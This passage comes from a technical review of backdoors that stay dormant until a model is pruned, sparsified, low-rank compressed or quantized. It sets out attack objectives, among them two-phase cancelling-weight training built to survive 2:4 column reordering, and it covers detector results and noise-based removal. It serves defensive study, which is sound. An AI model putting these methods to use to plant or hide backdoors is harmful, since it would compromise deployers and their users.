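| GTSRB | MobileNet | 98.1% → 96.7% | 99.2% ± 0.2 | 99.3% ± 0.3 |

Before pruning, the main version's models correctly classified at least 91.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of traffic signs with the trigger added, so the backdoors were dormant. The main version's results also varied less between runs, with a deviation of at most 8.9 points, compared with up to 37 points for one network in the quantization experiments.

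Pruning lowered the accuracy of the main version's models by 0.7 to 3.9 points, compared with at most 0.5 for 8-bit quantization. Tian and colleagues consider this loss normal for compression. The results table includes no clean models pruned at the same rate, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the attack.

A deployer would normally retrain the pruned model to recover the four points of lost accuracy, and automatic pruning tools often include this step. Tian and colleagues excluded retraining, arguing that a deployer who downloads a model may not have its training data, and used a tool adapted to work without it. The assumption that deployers won't retrain is the most doubtful one in the experiment, because retraining changes the weights that carry the backdoor.

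### Covering a range of pruning rates

An attacker may know only roughly how much the deployer will prune, so Tian and colleagues made three pruned copies of the model at every training step, one at the lowest expected rate, one at the highest and one at a random rate in between. The objective averages the losses of the three copies, so the same weights have to produce a working backdoor at all of these rates. To find the range of pruning rates for each layer, the attacker runs the pruning tool on a clean model at both ends of the overall range.

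Tian and colleagues trained models for overall pruning rates from 0.3 to 0.5 and then pruned them at rates up to 0.7. Within the 0.3 to 0.5 range, attack success stayed above 89% except for the VGG-16 for traffic signs, which reached only 65% at a rate of 0.3. Because this is the lightest pruning in the range, the tool may have left some of the suppressing filters in place. Outside the range, they describe attack success as still reasonably high.

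Models trained for a pruning rate of exactly 0.3 were less reliable than those trained for a range of rates. They worked well at 0.3, but in many cases attack success dropped quickly at other rates. On CIFAR-10, however, the models trained for a range were less accurate under light pruning. Their accuracy was still close to 90% over a wide range of rates, which a deployer would probably accept.

Tian and colleagues also tested the attack when the attacker guessed wrong about how the deployer's tool ranks filters. The attacker assumed that the tool adds up the absolute values of a filter's weights, but it used the filter's length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. These rules can rank filters differently. For example, a filter with weights of 0.3 and 0.3 has a larger sum than one with weights of 0.5 and 0 (0.6 against 0.5), but a smaller length (0.42 against 0.5). The attack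 remained effective. This was a mild test because both rules measure magnitude and will usually pick mostly the same filters. A tool that ranked filters by their effect on accuracy would be a harder test.

### An attack on 2:4 sparsity

With 2:4 sparsity, the tool always removes half the weights in each layer it prunes, which eliminates the attacker's main uncertainty. Guo and colleagues built their attack, Silent Until Sparse, on this regularity.

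Training has two phases. The attacker first decides which two weights in each group of four will survive, sets the other two aside, and trains the surviving weights as an ordinary backdoored model. Writing f_M for the model with only those weights, the loss is

l(f_M(x), y) + l(f_M(x_tr), t)

In the next phase, the attacker freezes the surviving weights, puts the others back and trains only these others. The loss is now

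l(f(x), y) + l(f(x_tr), y)

This is small when the trigger does not change the full model f's predictions. Training adjusts the restored weights to cancel the backdoor, and pruning later removes those weights. Ma and colleagues' two-step attack on mobile toolkits worked in much the same way.

The cancelling weights must stay small enough for the tool to remove them. In the simpler form of the attack, none of them may exceed the median magnitude in its group of four, so the two surviving weights remain the largest and the tool keeps them. After each update, the training program shrinks any cancelling weight that exceeds this limit.

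### When the tool reorders the columns

Deployers often let the pruning tool reorder the columns of a weight matrix before pruning it. The tool reorders the layer's inputs to match, which leaves the output unchanged but puts different weights together in groups of four. It searches for the order that gives the surviving weights the greatest total magnitude, because that usually preserves accuracy best.

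Reordering columns before pruning can undo the attacker's plan. Suppose a row has weights of magnitude 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one group and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 in the next. Without reordering, the tool keeps the two largest weights in each group, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, which total 2.2. If it first swaps the last two columns of one group with the last two of the other, it can keep 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which total 3.0. The pruned model then loses the 0.3 and 0.2 weights that the attacker had counted on and keeps the 0.7 and 0.6 weights that were supposed to be removed.

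Guo and colleagues therefore designed a stricter form, in which no cancelling weight may exceed the median magnitude in its whole row. In the example, the median is 0.45, so 0.7 and 0.6 would be too large. When every row meets this condition, the surviving weights are the larger half of each row. No other column order can give a greater total, so the tool keeps the same weights with or without reordering.

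This proof establishes which weights survive when a tool selects them by magnitude. It does not establish how well the surviving model responds to the trigger. That depends on the first phase of training, so the researchers had to measure it.

"Silent Until Sparse" tested a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST), eight networks on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer (ViT) on Tiny ImageNet, using Nvidia's pruning library. For comparison, it also adapted the joint training of Tian's group to 2:4 sparsity. The table gives attack success rates. "Group limit" and "row limit" are the two forms of the paper's own attack.

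| Data | Network | Group limit, before pruning | Row limit, before pruning | Joint training, before pruning | Joint training, after pruning with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Four-layer network | 0.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 2.7% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 77.3% |
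| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-161 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-101 | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 29.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 91.7% |

After pruning, attacks with the row limit succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on every network, with or without reordering. Attacks with the group limit did almost as well, and their only result below 99% was 94.6% on MNIST with reordering. Guo and colleagues report that the attack's success rate rises from under 5% before pruning to over 95% after it. The under-5% figure is an average, and the rate before pruning was as high as 9.5% on individual networks.

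Reordering lowered joint training's average from 99.4% to 67.9%, although it raised the total magnitude of the surviving weights by only about 2% to 3%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to joint training, which Tian and colleagues designed for whole filters and an automatic tool. An attacker who expected reordering could probably include it in the joint objective, as Tian's group did with a range of pruning rates, but no one seems to have tried this. Joint training also hid the backdoor better, with an average attack success rate before pruning of 1.4%, compared with 3.7% for the group limit and 4.1% for the row limit. The row limit restricts how strongly the other weights can cancel the backdoor, which would explain why it hid the backdoor least well.

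In Silent Until Sparse, pruning raised average clean accuracy by 0.9 points, from 92.5% to 93.4% with the group limit and from 92.0% to 92.9% with the row limit. Deleting half of a network's weights without retraining would normally lower its accuracy, so an experienced deployer might find the gain odd. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, accuracy probably rises because compression undoes the second phase of training.

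PyTorch's 2:4 tool prunes only fully connected layers, in which every input has a weight for every output. Most image classifiers have just one such layer, at the end, and it has too few weights to hide a backdoor. Guo and colleagues replaced it with three fully connected layers. The attack success rate was then 0% to 9.5% before pruning and at least 99.7% after. This makes the attack on PyTorch less natural, because a deployer who expected a standard ResNet-18 would receive one with two extra layers.

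Nvidia introduced circuits for 2:4 sparsity with its A100 data-centre chips, so the attack matters more for classifiers on servers than on phones.

### Pruning single weights, with controls

Evans and Tanner tested another kind of pruning, which sets the smallest individual weights to zero wherever they are. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with a joint objective that covered pruning rates of 10%, 20% and 50%. The table shows attack success rates averaged over repeated runs. As in the tests by Hong's group, a model unaffected by the trigger would apparently score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

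| Data | Network | Unpruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 16.8% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 12.2% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 12.1% | 41.3% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 13.3% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 95.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 0.7% | 85.4% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.6% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
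| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 27.0% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 89.0% |

As a control, the researchers trained the same networks with an ordinary backdoor. These models responded to the trigger 94.7% to 99.4% of the time at every pruning rate, including zero. Pruning alone therefore hardly affects how well a network recognises the white square. The jump in the table comes from the training objective, which hid the response until pruning.

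For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the 41.3% attack success rate at the lightest pruning has a standard deviation of 49.3, so the backdoor must have activated in some runs and stayed dormant in others. At 20% pruning, it worked in every run.

MobileNetV2 resisted light pruning on both datasets, even though the attacker had trained for those rates. Evans and Tanner attribute this to its design. Each block expands its signals into many channels before narrowing them again, and the expansion creates many very small weights. Pruning removes those weights first and reaches the important ones only at high rates. They did not test this explanation, but it would also fit the results of Tian's group, who deleted whole filters instead of scattered weights and activated backdoors in MobileNet at a rate of 0.3.

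The backdoor worked in MobileNetV2 at 50% pruning, so a deployer cannot rely on that architecture's resistance. On Tiny ImageNet, pruning at that level also reduced the backdoored model's clean accuracy from 42.0% to 36.0%, while the control lost only 0.2 points. The accuracy check might have caught the attack here.

### The quantization tests again

Evans and Tanner also repeated the 8-bit and 4-bit tests of Hong and colleagues. In six of the eight combinations of network and dataset, 8-bit quantization raised average attack success to between 85.7% and 99.6%. Five of these six backdoors were nearly dormant at full precision. The sixth, in the ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, already worked on 24.4% of images with the trigger, compared with 10% for a fully dormant backdoor.

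Both exceptions involved VGG16. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success averaged 73.4% with a deviation of 47.5, so some runs succeeded and others failed. On CIFAR-10, 8-bit quantization did not activate the backdoor. Attack success was 12.8% both before and after, with a deviation of only about 0.2, but it rose to 90.3% at 4 bits.

Hong's group had the same failure with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, so an unlucky run is an unlikely explanation. Evans and Tanner used quantization code from Hong's group, so the cause may be a detail that the two experiments share. The shared code also makes the repeats weaker confirmation of the earlier results than a fully independent test would be.

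### Low-rank compression

For low-rank compression, Evans and Tanner used the same networks, datasets and joint objective, but compressed only the last layer. This layer has one term per class, and the mildest compression kept eight of the ten terms on CIFAR-10 and 190 of the 200 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Data | Network | Attack success, before → after compression | Clean accuracy, before → after compression |
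|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 10.4% → 95.4% | 83.5% → 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 10.1% → 96.2% | 85.9% → 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10.0% → 98.4% | 93.7% → 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 10.3% → 98.1% | 92.4% → 91.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 0.6% → 98.0% | 40.6% → 39.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.5% → 98.8% | 41.5% → 41.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.7% → 99.4% | 58.3% → 57.2% |
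| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.6% → 98.6% | 42.3% → 41.3% |

Low-rank compression gave the clearest results of any kind of compression in the paper. Every backdoor was dormant at full rank and worked at the mildest compression tested. Stronger compression, down to three terms on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny ImageNet, changed attack success very little. Attack success for the controls, which had an ordinary backdoor, stayed between 95% and 99% throughout.

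The weakness is that hardly anyone would compress an image classifier this way. A standard ResNet-18 for 200 classes ends in a 200 by 512 matrix of 102,400 weights. Storing 190 terms takes 190 × (200 + 512) = 135,280 numbers, which is more than the original, and the layer shrinks only at 143 terms or fewer. At 100 terms, where the backdoor still worked 99.3% of the time, compression saves about 31,000 numbers in a network of roughly 11 million.

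A deployer who wanted a much smaller classifier would have to compress many layers. Evans and Tanner report that this reduced clean accuracy too much in their tests, so they compressed only the last layer. They did compress several layers of the language model Phi-2. Attack success on questions with a trigger word rose from 14% to 99.5%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87.5% to 55%. The control's accuracy stayed at 91%, so the training for the dormant backdoor had made the model fragile. The experiments show that low-rank compression can activate a backdoor in an image classifier, but a realistic attack would have to work when many layers are compressed, without such a loss of accuracy.

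### Weight clustering

We found no published test of whether weight clustering can activate a dormant backdoor. Our searches included TensorFlow's Model Optimization Toolkit, which offers clustering to app developers. The case that clustering can activate one is therefore based only on the mechanism.

Weight clustering lets an attacker change individual weights as long as the groups and their means stay the same. A layer with 10,000 weights and 16 shared values has only 16 means to preserve. The attacker could plant a backdoor in the clustered model and then adjust the individual weights to hide it, as in the two-phase attacks on quantization and 2:4 sparsity. Tian and colleagues describe clustering as an early form of quantization in which the permitted values depend on the weights instead of being evenly spaced.

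Weight clustering may be difficult to exploit, because the attacker has to guess the number of shared values and the grouping can depend on where the algorithm starts. Deployers may also retrain after clustering, as in TensorFlow's tutorial, which could move the shared values away from those the attacker planned. Most successful experiments on other kinds of compression left out retraining, although Guo and colleagues found that their backdoor survived it.

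### A backdoor added during pruning

In all of these attacks, the released model already contains the dormant backdoor and an honest deployer activates it. *RIBAC* (Phan, Shi and colleagues, 2022) instead studies an attacker who receives a clean model and plants the backdoor while pruning the model. The attacker could be a company that offers compression as a service.

The attacker gives every weight a score and keeps the weights with the highest scores, regardless of their magnitude. In the first stage of training, the attacker adjusts only the scores and the trigger, to find a set of weights that classifies clean images correctly but assigns images with the trigger to the target class. In the second stage, the attacker keeps that set fixed and adjusts the values of its weights and the trigger. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255, so it is practically invisible.

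On CIFAR-10, the pruned ResNet-18 classified every image with the trigger as the target class, even after the attacker had removed 31 of every 32 weights. Clean accuracy at that level was 91.8%, compared with 91.5% for ordinary magnitude pruning. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success was at least 99.7% at every pruning level.

The first stage alone gave a very high attack success rate, with a small loss of clean accuracy. In that stage, the attacker only chose which weights to delete and left the rest unchanged. QuRA exploits the same kind of freedom by using a hostile tool to choose how to round each weight, and it also depends on an optimized trigger.

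Like QuRA, RIBAC therefore provides evidence about untrustworthy compression services but little about dormant backdoors. The deployer can again redo the compression with a trusted tool. Comparing the two results would be less conclusive than with quantization, because a legitimate service may also retrain the surviving weights or select them by a criterion other than magnitude. It is therefore safer to use the trusted version.

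## Detection experiments before and after compression

In experiments on full-size models, the standard detectors found far fewer dormant backdoors than ordinary ones. They did much better on pruned models. Results on quantized models conflict, and much of the conflict comes from how researchers ran the detectors.

### Four detectors

Researchers published all four of these detectors between 2019 and 2021, for ordinary backdoors in full-precision models.

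Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors by using gradients to find, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any picture to that class. A pattern that makes the model classify every picture as an airplane normally has to cover much of the image, but a small square is enough if "airplane" is a backdoor's target class. The detector then calculates an anomaly index, which measures how far a class's pattern falls below the typical size, and reports a backdoor if the index exceeds 2.

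To use Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a tester trains many clean and backdoored models, runs the same inputs through all of them, and trains a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart by their output scores. This takes a lot of computing. Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 example models for each combination of network and dataset.

STRIP checks input images rather than the model itself. It makes several copies of an image, strongly perturbs each one, for instance by blending in another image, and compares the model's predictions. The predictions vary for a clean image of a cat, but an image with the trigger keeps getting the target class because the trigger still dominates after blending. STRIP measures this variation as entropy and treats low entropy as suspicious.

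ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) raises the output of one internal unit at a time and checks whether this pushes the model towards a particular class. For each unit that has this effect, it reconstructs a possible trigger and measures how often that trigger works. The version Ma and colleagues used flags a model as backdoored if the trigger's success rate is above 88%.

Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS depend on the model responding to a trigger, which the attacker has trained the full-size model not to do. MNTD could in principle do better, since it might detect other traces that the attacker's training leaves in the output scores.

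### Tests on full-size models

Tian and colleagues measured detection by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score clean models as more suspicious. The table compares ordinary backdoors with the main version of the dormant attack, which also imitates a clean model. The pruning figures are for the attack that targets a known pruning rate of 0.3.

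| Data | Network | MNTD: ordinary | MNTD: dormant, quantization | MNTD: dormant, pruning | Neural Cleanse: ordinary | Neural Cleanse: dormant, quantization | Neural Cleanse: dormant, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
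| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| GTSRB | MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With its threshold set to flag at most 10% of clean models, Neural Cleanse caught 87% of ordinary backdoors on average but only 17% of the dormant ones that quantization activates. When it flagged a model with a dormant backdoor, it usually identified the wrong target class.

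MNTD's average detection rate fell less, from 72% to 43% at the same rate of false alarms, and it still caught 68% of the dormant quantization backdoors in MobileNet on CIFAR-10. A repository that ran MNTD would therefore stop some of these models. The figures are rough because each combination had only five attacked models to compare with ten clean ones.

On traffic signs, MNTD usually rated models with the simpler version of the attack as less likely to be backdoored than clean models. Its AUC for the quantization attack was 0.05 on VGG-16, 0.19 on ResNet-18 and 0.31 on MobileNet, and for one pruning attack it was 0.01.

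Tian and colleagues suspected that MNTD was reacting to the part of the training that prepares a model for compression. To test this, they trained harmless models with the same objective but without the terms involving the trigger. On traffic signs, these models also looked cleaner to MNTD than normally trained ones, with AUCs of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.34 for quantization. These results support their explanation well. A tester could catch the attacked models by reversing MNTD's classifications, but would also flag harmless models prepared for compression, a common and legitimate practice.

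Ma and colleagues had similar results with their two-step attack on mobile toolkits. Neural Cleanse gave eight of nine dormant models an index below 2. The ninth, a ResNet50 for handwritten digits, had an index of 56.9, but the detector flagged two classes and neither was the target. STRIP could not distinguish pictures with the trigger from clean ones because their entropy overlapped. ABS and MNTD found nothing either, but both also missed ordinary backdoors in the same study, so we can learn little from their failure to detect dormant ones.

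Guo and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and ABS on unpruned models from Silent Until Sparse, their attack on 2:4 sparsity. They tested nine networks with both forms of the attack, and neither detector singled out the target class. ABS never ranked the target among the three most suspicious classes.

For Neural Cleanse, this is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight of the nine networks used CIFAR-10, where the trigger was a cartoon picture blended into the image instead of a small patch. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, so it might have missed this one even if the backdoor had been active. The experiment included no ordinary backdoor for comparison, and the researchers did not run either detector on the pruned models.

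### Tests on compressed models

Tian and colleagues then gave the detectors compressed models, using the main version of the attack on CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUC.

| Network | MNTD: pruned, known rate | MNTD: pruned, range of rates | MNTD: quantized | Neural Cleanse: pruned, known rate | Neural Cleanse: pruned, range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
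| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MobileNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

MNTD scored at least 0.89 in eight of nine settings, and Neural Cleanse scored at least 0.78 in five of six. The exception for both was a VGG-16 trained to work over a range of pruning rates. Neural Cleanse did worse than guessing on this model even though the backdoor was active, and the paper gives no reason. Both detectors ran on pruned models without changes because these are still ordinary floating-point models. Neural Cleanse has no results for quantized models because rounding left it without usable gradients.

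These scores strongly support testing after compression, but a deployer could not expect quite the same results. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the clean models were compressed too. If they were not, MNTD might partly have been detecting compression. A deployer also has to judge a single model against a threshold, which can be unreliable. At the standard threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged six of ten clean MobileNet traffic-sign classifiers as backdoored.

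Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on quantized models, with mixed results. An anomaly index above 2 counts as detecting a backdoor.

| Data | Network | Index before conversion (dormant) | Index after conversion (active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG16 | 1.66 | 2.72 |
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 56.9 (wrong classes) | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 1.07 | 3.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 1.16 | 3.11 |
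| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 1.73 | 3.25 |
| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 1.42 | 1.09 |

By these figures, the detector caught four of the nine active backdoors. The paper's text also gives a total of four, but its list of networks shares only the VGG16 for MNIST with this one. Quantization probably doesn't explain all five misses, because the detector also missed ordinary full-precision backdoors in two of these networks, the ResNet18 for MNIST and the ResNet50 for traffic signs. In a separate test with PyTorch Mobile, Neural Cleanse caught the backdoor with both of the toolkit's back-ends (2.57 and 3.32).

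STRIP worked on the quantized models in both TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, where pictures with the trigger again had much lower entropy than clean ones. The paper shows this in graphs but gives no detection rates. STRIP needs a picture that contains the trigger, which the researchers could supply but a deployer testing a new model could not. It is therefore useful mainly for screening pictures once the model is in service.

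ABS missed the backdoors in the quantized models. Ma and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of 8-bit activations makes harmless units look like compromised ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ABS also missed the ordinary backdoors at full precision. They also argue that ABS relies on one or a few units carrying the backdoor, which is rarely true in practice.

On VGG16 models for CIFAR-10, MNTD did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50 before quantization and 0.47 after. Tian's group got 0.89 to 1.00 on quantized models, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because VGG16 with CIFAR-10 was the one combination on which the group could not train the detector properly even for ordinary backdoors (an AUC of 0.60). Ma and colleagues, who also found MNTD unreliable on ordinary backdoors, attribute its failure to quantization changing the range of the output scores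 it reads. But because the detector already fails at full precision, its results cannot show how much harm quantization does.

In the QuRA attack, a hostile tool chooses how to round each weight during quantization. The backdoor is active as soon as the quantized model exists, so tests on QuRA cover only detection after compression. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* reports that Neural Cleanse flagged seven of nine quantized image classifiers and missed two vision transformers. UMD, a related detector that looks for pairs of classes connected by a trigger, flagged four of the nine, and MNTD again did poorly. With a differently optimized trigger, all nine models fell below Neural Cleanse's detection threshold.

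Some backdoors can evade a working detector even when it tests the compressed model. Ma and colleagues built a dormant backdoor that responds to the trigger only in pictures of one class. After quantization, it succeeded on 97.5% of those pictures, and all four detectors missed it. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS rely on the trigger working on any picture. An ordinary full-precision version of the same backdoor also evaded Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, so the detectors' weakness has little to do with compression.

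### A detector that could not read the model

*Quantization Blindspots*, a December 2025 study, reports that 8-bit quantization reduced the detection rate of five defences from 20% to zero, while the backdoors kept working more than 99% of the time. This seems to undermine the advice to test after compression, but the study tested the detectors on ordinary backdoors, which were active before and after quantization, rather than on dormant ones.

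The percentages are based on very few tests. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on traffic signs, and ran five defences on each. At full precision, Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors and the other four defences detected neither, a total of two detections in ten tests. At 8 bits, no defence detected either backdoor. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse detected the traffic-sign backdoor but not the CIFAR-10 one.

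The paper attributes the failures of the other four defences at full precision to standard settings not tuned for these models. Another possible explanation is that the test gives each defence the model and a set of clean images. STRIP cannot find a trigger in images that have none, and activation clustering and spectral signatures work by finding poisoned images among the training data. The study therefore provides useful evidence about only one detector.

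Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoor in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment. On the full-precision model, the pattern it found for the target class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 for all classes. On the 8-bit model, the patterns for all classes had exactly the same size, 27.9. The paper suggests that rounding distorted the search, so that it ended at the same poor solution each time.

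A simpler explanation is that the search got no gradient from the 8-bit model. Neural Cleanse optimizes a pattern to change the model's prediction while keeping the pattern small. Without a gradient from the model, only the size penalty affects the pattern, so it shrinks by the same amount for every class. This would produce the tie, and it fits the 4-bit result. The 4-bit model was simulated with rounded weights stored as floating-point numbers, so gradients could pass through it normally. The missed detection on CIFAR-10 at 4 bits probably has a different cause, since rounding had cut that model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

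*Quantization Blindspots* advises deployers to run detectors before quantization, whereas Tian and colleagues and Guo and colleagues advise testing after compression. Testing before quantization suits ordinary backdoors, because detectors work best on the full-precision model. A dormant backdoor does not respond to its trigger until the model is compressed, so deployers also need to test the compressed model, using a detector that works on it. If the detector's search relies on gradients and the compressed model does not provide them, a result of "no backdoor" is not evidence that the model is clean. Deployers can check for this problem by first planting an ordinary backdoor in another model, compressing that model in the same way, and seeing whether the detector finds the backdoor.

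### Making a compressed model testable

Li and colleagues consider gradient-based defences largely infeasible on quantized models because gradients pass so poorly through rounded values. This is true of the converted file, but a tester doesn't have to use that file. Neural Cleanse alters the input image and leaves the weights unchanged, so weights that have already been rounded act as constants and do not block the gradient. Rounding the activations does block it, because activations change with the image.

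A tester could round the weights exactly as the quantization toolkit does, store them as floating-point numbers, and leave the activations unrounded. Ma and colleagues' backdoors worked equally well under three different treatments of activations, so they would probably be active in this copy. To round the activations too, the tester could use the straight-through estimator, which attackers already use to train these models. Tian and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

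The file format is a greater obstacle for someone who has only the converted model, because they would first have to rebuild the network from the file, as Wei and colleagues did with models from Android apps. The deployer who did the conversion can build the floating-point copy directly from the original model and the conversion settings, then check that it gives the same answers as the converted file on a few hundred pictures.

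Every compressed version needs its own test, since a backdoor can be dormant in one and active in another. Neural Cleanse takes longer on models with more classes because it searches for a pattern for each class. Guo and colleagues did not run it on a vision transformer with 200 classes because the search would have taken several days of GPU time. Testing three compressed versions of that model would require 600 searches. This is a burden for a repository that wants to cover every format its users might choose, but many deployers ship only one or two versions.

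### Comparing the two models' answers

A deployer who has both the original and compressed models could also run them on the same images and look for disagreements. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* proposes this kind of differential testing but lists validating it as an open problem. Testing the exact quantized model would have exposed the planted behaviour in all of the paper's experiments, although the researchers had planted it themselves and knew what to look for.

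When the trigger is unknown, comparing an image classifier's predictions on ordinary images before and after compression would reveal very little, because the attacker has trained both versions to classify those images correctly. Some predictions will differ, but quantization also changes a few predictions in a clean model.

Adding random patterns to the pictures would not help much either. Even if the tester knew that the trigger was a six-by-six square of black and white pixels in one corner, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible patterns. A model may respond to a pattern close to the trigger, and obvious candidates such as a white square are quick to test, but an attacker can easily choose something less obvious.

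A directed search is more promising. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that changes the compressed model's predictions. The tester could also require that the pattern leave the original model's predictions unchanged. A dormant backdoor's trigger meets both conditions because the attacker trained the model that way. The extra condition might also reduce false alarms, since a class that is naturally easy to imitate should be easy to imitate in both versions. Searching on pictures of one class at a time might find the class-specific backdoor that all four detectors missed, but it would require many more searches. None of the detection experiments above tried this approach, and it could still raise false alarms on pictures that the original model only just classifies correctly.

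Comparing the compressed and full-precision models could be most useful after deployment, when the attacker supplies the trigger. Suppose a phone sends a sample of its pictures to a server that runs the full-precision model. If one shows a stop sign with the trigger, the phone's compressed model will classify it as a speed limit sign and the server's model as a stop sign. One disagreement could be an accident, but repeated disagreements in which the phone's model predicts the same class would be suspicious. The deployer would have to keep the full-precision model running and collect users' pictures, and the check would miss any attack outside the sample. It would also miss an ordinary backdoor, because both models would give the same wrong classification.

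## Removal experiments

A deployer who cannot tell whether a model has a dormant backdoor can apply a removal method to every model they download. The two simplest methods, adding random noise to the weights and retraining briefly on clean images, each work on some attacks and fail on others. Methods designed for dormant backdoors usually cut attack success to a few percent, but there have been few tests against attackers who knew about these methods, and those tests were weak.

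### Random noise

Ma and colleagues used their two-step attack to plant backdoors in two CIFAR-10 models, a ResNet50 and a VGG16. Before quantizing the models, they added Gaussian noise (random, mostly small positive and negative amounts) to the full-precision weights. A little noise removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. More noise brought the backdoor back, and still more reduced both attack success and accuracy.

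According to the paper, the first drop happens because noise moves many weights to a neighbouring integer, for example from 54 to 53 or 55. This fits the earlier example of a unit that activates because twenty weights of 0.051 all round up to 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 pushes about half of them below the midpoint of 0.05, so they round to 0. The rounded weights then total about 1.0 on average, close to the full-precision value, and the unit usually stays inactive.

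The backdoor returns because the second step of the attack hides it by making small adjustments to the weights of a model in which it already works. Stronger noise swamps these adjustments but not the backdoor itself, so even the full-precision model begins to respond to the trigger.

Hong and colleagues got a very different result with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They added noise as large as the changes quantization makes and repeated the test ten times. Attack success after quantization was still about 99%.

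The amount of noise probably does not explain the disagreement. In Ma's experiment, the noise that removed the backdoor changed almost every integer by at most one, so it too was about the size of a rounding error. Hong's noise was strong enough to defeat another attack on the same kind of network. With the noise added, a ResNet18 trained to lose its accuracy at 8 bits classified 92% of images correctly at that precision, but still only 13% at 4 bits.

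The attack method is a better explanation, and later experiments support it. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (June 2026) uses the same networks to test noise against Hong's joint training and an attack originally designed for language models, which works much like Ma's two-step attack. The table shows attack success at 8 bits for different standard deviations of the noise.

| Data | Network | Attack | No noise | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
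|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | Two-step | 97.0% | 13.4% | 8.6% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | Joint | 96.6% | 96.2% | 46.9% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Two-step | 97.5% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Joint | 98.2% | 98.2% | 65.3% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | Two-step | 97.3% | 18.7% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | Joint | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 34.6% |
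| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Two-step | 97.9% | 51.5% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Joint | 99.7% | 98.8% | 4.9% | 96.3% |
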